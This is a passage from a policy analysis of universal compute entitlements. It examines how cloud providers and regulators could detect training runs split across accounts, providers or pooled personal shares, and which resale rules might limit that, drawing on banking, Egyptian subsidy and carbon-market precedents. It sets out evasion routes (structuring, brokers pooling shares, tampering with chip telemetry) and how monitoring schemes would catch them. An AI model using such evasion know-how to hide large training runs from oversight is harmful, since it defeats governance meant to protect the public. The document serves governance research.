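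IRS criminal investigators defend the current threshold. They report a 98% conviction rate and an average prison sentence of 42 months in fiscal 2023–25 for their cases that used bank filings of any kind. These figures suggest that the filings are useful once investigators have a suspect, but they don't show how much structuring the banks miss, which a compute regulator would most want to know.

Some banks told GAO that the rules for adding up transactions were unclear, and some law enforcement agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people were no use to them. A compute issuer could easily cause similar problems. If a tenth of Americans sold their share every month and the issuer reported each sale, it would file about 400 million reports a year, more than 20 times as many as banks file on cash transactions.

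### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies do for AI regulators roughly what banks do for the police. They would keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, check customers' identities and their claims about what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. They would also help protect AI models from theft. This built on *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which had recommended identity checks for these customers, as Microsoft had before it.

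Cloud companies already have much of the information they would need to notice pooling or resale. They record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because that determines the bill. They also monitor power consumption and network traffic to keep their machines running, but they don't normally look at a customer's programs or data. Heim and colleagues add that customers can falsify many of their personal details but can hardly alter the billing records. A cloud company may therefore know much more about how much computing took place than about who it was for.

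A cloud provider can rule out many customers from billing records alone. Someone who rents 1,000 H100s for a year can do at most about 3 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision, even if the chips run at full speed the whole time. The provider can be sure, without knowing anything about the program, that this customer didn't reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations on those machines.

For a larger customer, the company also has to work out whether the chips were training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether readings such as a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use could reveal this. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs as training. It did less well on some jobs that the researchers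 had disguised. The tests were also small in scale, using at most eight chips together.

Whether a 3% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how many customers the company has to check. If 200 customers rent enough chips to need checking and none of them is training a model, the company will flag about six by mistake, and an inspector could visit all six. If a million people each use a small compute share, the same rate produces 30,000 false alarms. Heim and colleagues worried that even a 5% error rate could be too high when they assumed a small group of very large customers.

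### Adding up a customer's jobs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026) describes a way to detect split training runs from these records. Seferis and Fist presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference.

Each cloud company first sorts its customers' jobs into training, possible training and everything else. It looks at the total number of operations, the computing speed and how fast the machines exchange data, and it may also ask customers what they are doing. Any job that might be training stays on the list of possible runs, because the method is designed to avoid missing a run even if that means more false alarms.

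The next step is to add up the compute used by all of one customer's possible training jobs, including those at other cloud providers. Jobs that follow one another count together, since each may continue training the same model. Jobs that run at the same time count together if they exchange a lot of data. If a customer's jobs use 4 × 10^24 operations at one provider, 3 × 10^24 at a second and 5 × 10^24 at a third, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. Someone then inspects the customer's work, because the total doesn't show whether the jobs trained one model or several.

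A developer who wants to reach 10^25 operations within 18 months needs about 530 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for the whole period. Their combined speed would be visible from the first weeks, giving an early warning long before the total came near the threshold.

### What the method takes for granted

Seferis and Fist list five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
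- These companies can measure each job without reading the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with one another or with a central body, using customer numbers instead of names.
- A developer wants the finished model within about 18 months, because a much slower run would produce a model that was already out of date.

The second and fifth are the safest. The number of companies looks doubtful at the EU's threshold, since a 100-day run there takes about 2,900 H100s and some start-ups have that many to spare. Seferis and Fist say the exact number doesn't matter, which is fair if all the companies share their reports, but each extra company is one more that has to join.

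The real gaps are in identifying customers and sharing reports. As CNAS (2026) pointed out in June, American cloud companies had no binding duty to do either, and the November chip rule has changed that only for data centres that might serve Chinese companies. A bill before Congress would go further. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), it would bring remote access under export law, which could require cloud companies to verify both their buyers and the people who use the computing.

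One case shows how little oversight there was of remote chip use. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* reports that this was discovered only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Renting the chips remotely was generally legal at the time, so Amazon had not necessarily missed a violation. But a single institution using a single cloud company is far easier to notice than a pool of many people's accounts.

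Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method itself could fail if developers learned to train frontier models in separate parts that hardly need to communicate. They thought this unlikely, based on experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters. Decentralised projects such as Covenant-72B have since trained much larger models, though still with far less compute than the EU's threshold.

The proposal also hasn't been tested in the field. Seferis and Fist set out the steps and consider how a customer might split a run, but they didn't try the method on any company's records, so nobody knows how many innocent customers it would flag. They expect false alarms to be tolerable because so few companies can afford frontier training, but that reason would no longer hold under a universal compute entitlement.

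### Three ways to run an entitlement

How well any of this would work for personal compute shares depends on who runs the machines.

| System | Who can measure the computing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One issuer with one ledger | The issuer, for every share | Nobody independent checks the issuer |
| Several competing clouds | Each company, for its own part | Combining the records |
| Hardware in private hands | Nobody, unless the chips report their own use | Finding the chips |

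A single issuer would both hand out the shares and run the chips. Heim and colleagues think a company can fairly easily detect a training run spread across its own data centres, because it has all the records. The issuer would also know the size of each person's share. If everyone gets 88 hours a year, an account that uses 5,000 must have got the rest from other people.

Such a system could be easier to watch than today's market, where no one has a complete list of customers and each company sees only its own machines. Even today, a provider can sometimes connect accounts that have nothing in common on paper. Anthropic says it traced the accounts used for distillation to particular companies, although by then it had answered millions of requests from those accounts.

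Detection also depends on whether the issuer is willing to look. An AI company that issued shares in its own computing might be reluctant if it earned fees from brokers or trained large models on the same machines. Heim and colleagues warn that a company that is both a cloud provider and an AI developer has reasons to file false reports, and that regulators may need whistleblowers or direct inspections in such cases. A government issuer would have less commercial interest in hiding a large run, but it might have secret projects.

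If people could choose which cloud company to spend their share with, as in Frazier's proposal for token allowances, each company would see only part of a broker's activity. Combining the companies' records is difficult because they reveal commercial secrets, and rivals that exchange details about their customers may run into trouble under antitrust law. Adding up each person's use would be easier under a universal scheme than in the ordinary cloud market, because the scheme would need a single identity number for each person to stop anyone claiming twice, and the companies could use the same number to match their records.

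High thresholds also make split runs easier to notice. If someone divided a run of 10^26 operations equally among eight cloud providers, each would still host 1.25 × 10^25, more than the EU's threshold, and should notice such a large workload. Heim and colleagues make a similar argument for setting a threshold just above the current frontier. The EU's lower threshold gives less of this protection.

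Hardware in private hands is the hardest of the three to watch. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that renting out computing has an advantage over selling chips because the cloud company can see how much each customer uses and can shut off access at any time. Someone who has given away a chip can do neither. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used would still exist inside the chip, but they note that a regulator could trust those readings only if the chip prevented its owner from tampering with them. An issuer could in principle hand out only chips with that protection, but that would mean putting a government monitoring device in every home that had one.

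### Who is behind the accounts?

In all three systems, adding up compute by customer fails to detect pooling if a broker's holders look unrelated. Someone who uses a hundredth of an H100 for a year performs about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, 1/80,000 of the EU's threshold. The method Seferis and Fist propose examines one customer number at a time, and no holder's total would stand out. Each holder would also pass an identity check.

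Banks have the same difficulty, so their duty covers transactions made on behalf of someone else. For compute, the equivalent party is the beneficial owner. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the financial sector's more thorough checks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer and its owners. They could recommend such expensive checks because they expected only a few customers to need them. If a basic check cost $100 a person, checking the 800,000 holders needed for a run at California's threshold would cost $80 million, compared with about $207 million for the computing.

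The United States recently tried to find out who owns its companies, and mostly failed. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, the Treasury began in 2024 to require some companies to report their real owners to FinCEN. The law drew many lawsuits and strong opposition from industry, and one business group wanted FinCEN to delete the reports it already had, according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all American companies and citizens. GAO (2026) reports that the Treasury had given six law enforcement agencies access to the information, so investigators evidently wanted it.

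Even a complete register of this kind would not reveal most compute pools, because it lists who owns companies. A broker's holders are private individuals who own their accounts and have agreed to let someone else use them, perhaps just by ticking a box in a phone app.

Starting from the jobs instead of the names may be more promising. Chips that are training one model have to exchange data, no matter whose shares they are running on. Seferis and Fist already use this traffic to connect jobs that belong to one customer. If a cloud company applied the same test to all its customers at once, 800,000 people's shares working on one model would show up as one job, and the company could then ask who was in charge of it. This would be simplest for a single issuer, and hard for rival clouds unless they compared their network records. It would not detect pooled tokens, because each request to a finished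 model is separate and doesn't need to exchange data with the others.

### Registers, inspections and people who talk

Regulators could also keep track of the chips themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the institute's proposed treaty, which would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. After studying distributed training, the institute added a limit on the chips' total memory. It estimates that the memory limit would make a secret frontier-scale training run cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

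MIRI chose a limit of 16 H100s so that ordinary people would never exceed it by accident. If a hardware entitlement gave Plan A's chips to citizens, each American would get nearly 15 H100s. That is just below the limit, so almost the entire stock of chips could belong to owners who had no duty to register. The proposal also covers smaller groups of chips that work together over a network, but MIRI concedes that this rule is difficult to enforce.

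An issuer that gave out chips would at least start with a full list of who had them. To keep the list accurate, it would have to require holders to report every sale, as many countries do with cars. The register would then have 10,000 entries for a broker who bought 10,000 chips, but none for a broker who only borrowed the chips' computing time.

Whistleblowers are useful because they don't depend on any measurement. MIRI argues that a secret network of tens of thousands of sites would need technicians to visit each one, and that nobody could guarantee that all of them would stay silent. A pool of personal shares involves even more people, but most of them would know very little. A holder who sells her hours through an app can report that the app exists, but that isn't secret if selling is legal. Only the project's own staff could report that the hours were being used to train an unreported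 frontier model.

Inspections can follow up on a tip or a suspicious total. The treaty would let the United States and China inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence from one site might lead inspectors to the rest of a network. Such inspections are reasonable for a warehouse full of chips but much less acceptable for people's homes, which American police generally can't search without a warrant.

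Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the US Constitution probably allows the government to require cloud companies to report objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. But Lu says that forcing the companies to open a customer's encrypted data might be an unconstitutional search, and that forcing them to build decryption tools would probably violate their freedom of speech. Lu also objects to rules that would make a company judge whether a model could be dangerous, such as the one the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

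Each holder's total use is the easiest figure to collect lawfully, but it would reveal the least about a pool because each total would look normal. Records of which machines exchanged data would reveal more, and a court might well allow their collection because they probably count as measurements rather than content. Finding out who directs the accounts would mean looking into private agreements and payments between individuals. Such inquiries might affect a few dozen companies in today's cloud market, but under a universal entitlement they could affect anyone who had ever sold or lent a share.

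## Could an entitlement be designed so that resale does no harm?

Instead of investigating private deals afterwards, an issuer can restrict them in advance by choosing what it hands out and what people may do with it. None of the seven main options prevents every harmful use, and most leave honest holders worse off. The table compares the options for someone who gets a hundredth of an H100 and uses none of it. At the late-November rental price, that share is worth $258 a year.

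| Design | What the holder can legally get in a year | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on transfer | Nothing | People lend their accounts anyway |
| Unused shares expire | Up to $258 if sales are legal, but only by selling month by month | People sell more readily, because unused hours are lost |
| Sale only to the issuer | $206, if the issuer pays 80% of the market price | A secretive buyer pays more |
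| Registered exchange | Close to $258 | The registered user is working for someone else |
| Limit on what one party controls | Somewhat less than $258 | Several parties act together |
| Hosted inference only | Depends on whether tokens are saleable | Buyers run agents or train on the answers |
| Cash instead of compute | $258 | Some people still can't afford the AI they need |

### A ban on selling

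In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka argue for something close to a ban on resale, though for universal basic capital rather than compute. They would stop people from accumulating holdings as well as transferring them. In their model, nearly all income eventually comes from capital, so incomes are only as equal as capital ownership. The ability to work is spread fairly evenly because each person has one brain and can't buy another. Capital would stay spread out in the same way if people couldn't sell it or add to it.

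The paper's argument concerns inequality, not safety, and its policy analysis assumes that humanity has already avoided an AI takeover. If 80,000 people with equal shares form a cooperative and train one model, the run reaches the EU threshold even though ownership stays equal. If they sell to thousands of small businesses instead, ownership becomes less equal, but nobody carries out a large run. The argument is also weaker for compute than for capital, because the issuer gives the seller a new share the next month.

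John Roemer's 1994 coupon scheme has a less strict rule, under which people could trade their claims but not sell them for cash. *Equal Shares* (Roemer 1996) describes an economy in which people buy ordinary goods with dollars and company shares with coupons, and can't legally exchange one for the other. Each citizen gets an equal portion of the coupons on reaching adulthood. Someone who has bought shares in a steel company can sell them for coupons and buy shares in a bakery chain, and she collects dividends in dollars while she holds shares. A rich neighbour can't use dollars to buy her shares. When she dies, her shares and unspent coupons go back to the state for redistribution.

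Roemer also rules out gifts. Wright (2000), in *Real Utopian Proposals for Reducing Income and Wealth Inequality*, explains that a gift is in effect a sale at a price of zero, and a buyer could easily pay for a "gift" in private.

Wright contrasts the coupons with privatisation vouchers, which he says people quickly lost because nothing stopped them from selling. But Czechs couldn't legally cash in their points either, and funds collected most of them anyway. Wright expects most people to invest in mutual funds under Roemer's scheme too. The coupons would therefore keep wealth fairly equal but might not keep control dispersed, and control is what matters for a training run.

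Wright also found a way for people to turn coupons into cash without selling them. Older people, who prefer money now to growth later, might use their coupons to invest in a company that pays out everything it owns as dividends until its shares are worthless. The compute equivalent might be a club that takes over its members' hours and gives them a free phone plan. Regulators would have to decide which benefits count as payment, and they could have thousands of clubs to check.

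Roemer knew about such problems. According to The Bactra Review's *A Future for Socialism*, he wanted to restrict international investment mainly to stop citizens from cashing in their coupons indirectly. The reviewer thinks Roemer trusted the software too much. In the main review, *The Red Monday Efficient Allocation Blues*, Shalizi still suspects that the coupon economy could work, but doubts that anyone will adopt it soon.

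### Shares that expire

If unused hours expire each month, nobody can stockpile them. With each person entitled to a hundredth of an H100, a 100-day training run at the EU threshold would need about 290,000 people to pool their hours as they receive them. If they could save up five years' worth, 16,000 people would be enough.

Expiry is hard on people whose needs are uneven, such as a student with a big project every June, and it gives everyone else more reason to sell. Egypt's bread ration had a gentler rule. After a 2014 reform, each person could buy 150 subsidised loaves a month, but a household could buy no more than 40 a day, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *Facing the challenge* (2014). A family of four could catch up on a missed day but couldn't collect the whole month's bread at once.

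A compute issuer could likewise let people save their hours but cap how many they use per day. If the cap were twice the average daily allowance, a 100-day run would still take about 145,000 people, however many hours they had saved.

### Selling back to the issuer

Egypt also pays people for the bread they don't buy. IFPRI's *The Tamween Food Subsidy System in Egypt* (2018) puts the market price of a loaf at about 35 piastres, of which the customer paid 5 and the government 30. For each loaf it didn't buy, a family got 10 piastres in points on its ration card to spend on other groceries. This left the government 20 piastres better off per loaf and gave the family a legal use for bread it didn't need. IFPRI reports that the points saved about 11 billion Egyptian pounds ($1.35 billion) in fiscal 2016.

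*How Egypt is struggling to end corruption in wheat* (Knecht, 2016), a Reuters report, gives a less favourable account of the cards themselves. It cites ministry data showing that use of subsidised flour rose from 750,000 tonnes in February 2014 to 955,000 a year later, after many provinces had switched to the cards. People in the industry said some bakers were recording sales that had never happened. The supplies minister called the problem "very marginal and minor" and said the government had dealt with it.

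A buy-back gives holders a reason to watch for this kind of fraud, because a family loses points whenever a baker records a loaf it didn't buy. EnterpriseAM reported a plan to raise the payment to 20 piastres a loaf, which one unnamed source linked to manipulation by bakers. The plan would also have cut the ration from five loaves a day to four. For compute, a buy-back could make dormant accounts much safer. If the issuer automatically paid people for unused hours, customers of a phone company that secretly used their hours wouldn't receive the payment they expected.

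A buy-back also answers part of the main objection to a ban, which is that banning resale drives sales underground and hurts the poorest holders most. People who sell American food benefits illegally often get about half their value. At that rate, the holder of an unused compute share would get $129 a year, and might have to give a stranger her password. If the issuer bought the share back at 80% of the market price, she would get $206 without going through a private broker.

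Brokers might still try to outbid the issuer, whose offer of 80% of the market price comes to $2.36 per chip-hour. If managing each holder costs $10 a year, as assumed earlier, an ordinary broker can pay at most $1.81 per chip-hour for shares of a thousandth of an H100, which is less than the issuer offers. For shares of a hundredth, a broker can pay up to $2.84, beating the issuer by up to 48 cents per chip-hour, or $42 a year per person. To prevent this, the issuer would have to pay about 96% of the market price.

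A buyer who wants secrecy could offer more than the buy-back price. A training run at the EU threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, so paying an extra dollar per chip-hour would add only $7 million to its cost. The buy-back is therefore better at helping people who need money than at stopping a determined evader. It would at least make such a buyer more conspicuous, since people would wonder why an app was offering more than the official price.

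The payment must also keep up with the market price. According to IFPRI's *Higher wheat prices push Egypt to increase price of subsidized bread*, families still earned 10 points for each loaf they didn't buy in 2024, when the market price had reached 100–200 piastres. If a point was still worth a piastre, the payment had fallen from 29% of the market price to 10% or less. A family could make at least 80 piastres by buying a subsidised loaf for 20 and reselling it.

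A buy-back also concentrates compute with the issuer. If every American had a hundredth of an H100 and sold back half of it, the issuer would control 1.7 million chips, about as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. An AI company that issued the shares would have recovered its own chips at a discount. A government would have to decide who could use the chips next, and would probably rent them to the companies that already had the most compute.

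### An exchange and a limit

A registered exchange would make pooling easy, so its safety depends almost entirely on its records of who uses each hour.

California's carbon market already requires fairly detailed disclosures about trades. A company that transfers allowances under an exchange agreement has to name the exchange and the contract and give the closing date and price, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. A compute regulator would also need to know how the compute is used. An exchange could require each buyer to name a project, and the data centre could then release the hours only to that project's job. But a buyer could still be working for somebody else, as the relays that resell AI access do today.

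California also limits how many allowances one company may hold or buy at auction, according to IETA's *Business brief California ETS* (2025). Companies under common control share a single limit. In its guidance, the California Air Resources Board (CARB, 2015) assumes that such companies will coordinate their trading. A 2026 CARB proposal would widen the test for which companies are grouped together to cover people who have roles at more than one company, as well as commodity pool operators and trading advisers.

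This wider test seems closer to what compute would need than the ownership limits in Iceland's fisheries, because a broker may manage thousands of shares without owning any. But it also affects more innocent people. CCCA, an industry group, supported the proposal overall but warned that this part could burden the consultants and advisers many traders rely on to follow the market's highly technical rules.

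A limit on the compute each broker controls would have to be very low. Suppose the limit were 80 chip-years a year, a tenth of what it takes to reach the EU threshold. If each member's share were a hundredth of an H100, a broker could have 8,000 members. Their hours would be worth about $2.1 million, and a 4% fee would bring in roughly $83,000. That is barely enough to employ one person, so few professional brokers would bother. Ten brokers could still reach the threshold together, and one could add rented chips to its members' hours, so data centres would also have to count related jobs as one.

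*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a system for public control of AI agents that releases no compute until supporters sufficiently outnumber opponents. Further support then releases more, up to a safety ceiling that supporters can't raise. If an issuer applied this to pooled shares and set a project's ceiling at 500 chip-years, the project would get no more from 5 million members than from 50,000, so its organisers would gain nothing by recruiting the rest. They might try to split the project into several instead.

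### Tokens only, or cash

If an entitlement covers only inference on the provider's machines, nobody can use it directly to train a large model, however many shares they collect. Most people would lose little, since few want to train a model, but researchers would lose a lot. This design also wouldn't prevent people from pooling agents or companies from training their own models on the answers. The relay market suggests that people would resell tokens whatever the contract said.

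Giving people cash instead of compute would leave them no compute shares to pool. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments should fund a universal basic income by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that he also wants wage insurance and tax incentives for employers to avoid layoffs. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026), a British member of parliament, argues for a dividend fund in Britain. Egypt plans to replace its ration subsidies with cash payments this fiscal year.

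People could still pool their money. If 80,000 of them gave $258 each, they would have about $21 million, enough to rent the chips for a training run at the EU threshold. But the cloud company would see one very large customer rather than 80,000 small accounts.

How the government raises the money affects how long the payments would reduce inequality. In the model used by Growiec and his co-authors, a tax on tokens reduces inequality only for a while, because AI software eventually earns a negligible share of income. A tax on chips and robots continues to reduce it because their share of income grows.

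But cash doesn't guarantee access to AI. O'Malley imagines AI agents that manage people's money and negotiate with the government over their benefits, and he worries that richer people will be able to do more with them. An extra $22 a month wouldn't pay for the $100 plan he can't comfortably afford now.

In *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, the economist James Tobin wanted to give the poor cash and distribute certain essentials equally outside the market, according to Dimand (2003). A government could similarly pay people cash and give them a modest token allowance they couldn't sell. Whether AI is essential is debatable today, but it would be much less so if people needed an AI agent to claim their benefits.

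### A research pool that registers

A rule strict enough to stop a secret training run could also stop a patients' group from studying its own disease. Such a group may have little money but many members who would gladly donate their compute hours. Universities and cooperatives could also pool shares for research.

Public programmes such as Europe's EuroHPC AI Factories and the US National AI Research Resource already offer researchers computing time. But *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that such programmes let whoever writes the allocation rules decide who gets access. A committee that favours common diseases could turn down research on a rare one every year. Personal shares would give patients with that disease another way to get computing time for the research.

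Suppose 90,000 people affected by inherited diseases each assign their share of compute for a year, a hundredth of an H100, to a registered pool. The register lists the members, the purpose, the organisation in charge and the total of 900 chip-years, which would cost about $23 million to rent. The pool uses 800 chip-years, or just over 10^25 FLOP, to train a medical model and keeps the rest for testing it.

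| Rule | Would the pool have duties? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it releases a general-purpose model in the EU. It would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | No. The run is about a tenth of their threshold. |
| November 2026 chip rule | No, unless a company based in China or another listed country gets the computing. In that case, the data centre might need a licence. |
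| Executive Order 14110, revoked | It would have had to report the run if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The limit for those was 10^23, a hundredth of this run. |

The EU duties depend on what the group builds. A model that only predicts protein shapes probably isn't general-purpose, and the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The duties could well apply to a medical chatbot that the group released to the public. Registration would also identify the provider.

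The data centre could run all the pooled hours as one job, and the regulator would know the planned total before training began. The danger is that a pool could state a false purpose, such as a disease charity that is really a front for a developer. Chip logs can't show what a model is for, but officials could compare the job's size and length with the plan and ask to test the finished model.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the cloud companies that can enforce export controls could also monitor a shared pool and apply graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated breaches. Such penalties would suit a charity that accidentally exceeded its plan, but they would be little help once somebody had trained a dangerous model.

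Members also need some protection from whoever runs the pool. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) proposes equal votes regardless of how much each member contributes, but acknowledges that a party supplying most of the computing could still control the project by threatening to stop. A patient with one share in 90,000 couldn't do that, but the company that hosts the chips could, unless its contract with the issuer prevented it.

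### Who gets turned away

All of these designs need an identity check, because the issuer has to give each person exactly one share. California's carbon registry asks account representatives for documents such as a passport and for details of any felony conviction in the past five years, according to Justia (2024). These checks are reasonable for people who manage a company's permits, but in a universal scheme they would exclude people who have no papers and could discourage people with a criminal record from claiming.

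Egypt's bread subsidy, which reached about 73 million people in 2023, shows how many people a change in the rules can affect. In June 2026, the ministry began to enforce its eligibility criteria strictly, and it preliminarily estimates that about 2.5 million ration cards have recently dropped out of the system. *Egypt weighs prepaid card to sell subsidized bread to all citizens* (Hussein, 2026) reports that some people learned of their suspension from a message on their bread receipt. They can't pay full price at the same bakery, because the government fines subsidised bakeries for selling to anyone without a card. These people lost their cards over eligibility, not a failed identity check, but someone locked out of a compute account by mistake could end up in much the same position.

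Checks on holders also do little about fraud by insiders. In 2017, Egyptian authorities charged two employees of a ration card company with fraudulently creating a million cards, according to Enterprise's *Employees at subsidy smart card manufacturer arrested, charged with graft* (2017). If each card had carried a hundredth of an H100, together they would have provided the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. A year of that compute would be enough for a training run at California's threshold, even if no real holder sold their share.

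California's registry allows a milder check for some account representatives, who can give their documents to their employer. A senior officer then confirms that the representatives meet the requirements, and the company keeps the documents. A clinic or library could similarly vouch for someone who has no passport. An issuer could also reserve its strictest checks for people who organise pools or run large jobs, since someone who uses only her own 88 chip-hours a year is nowhere near any training threshold.
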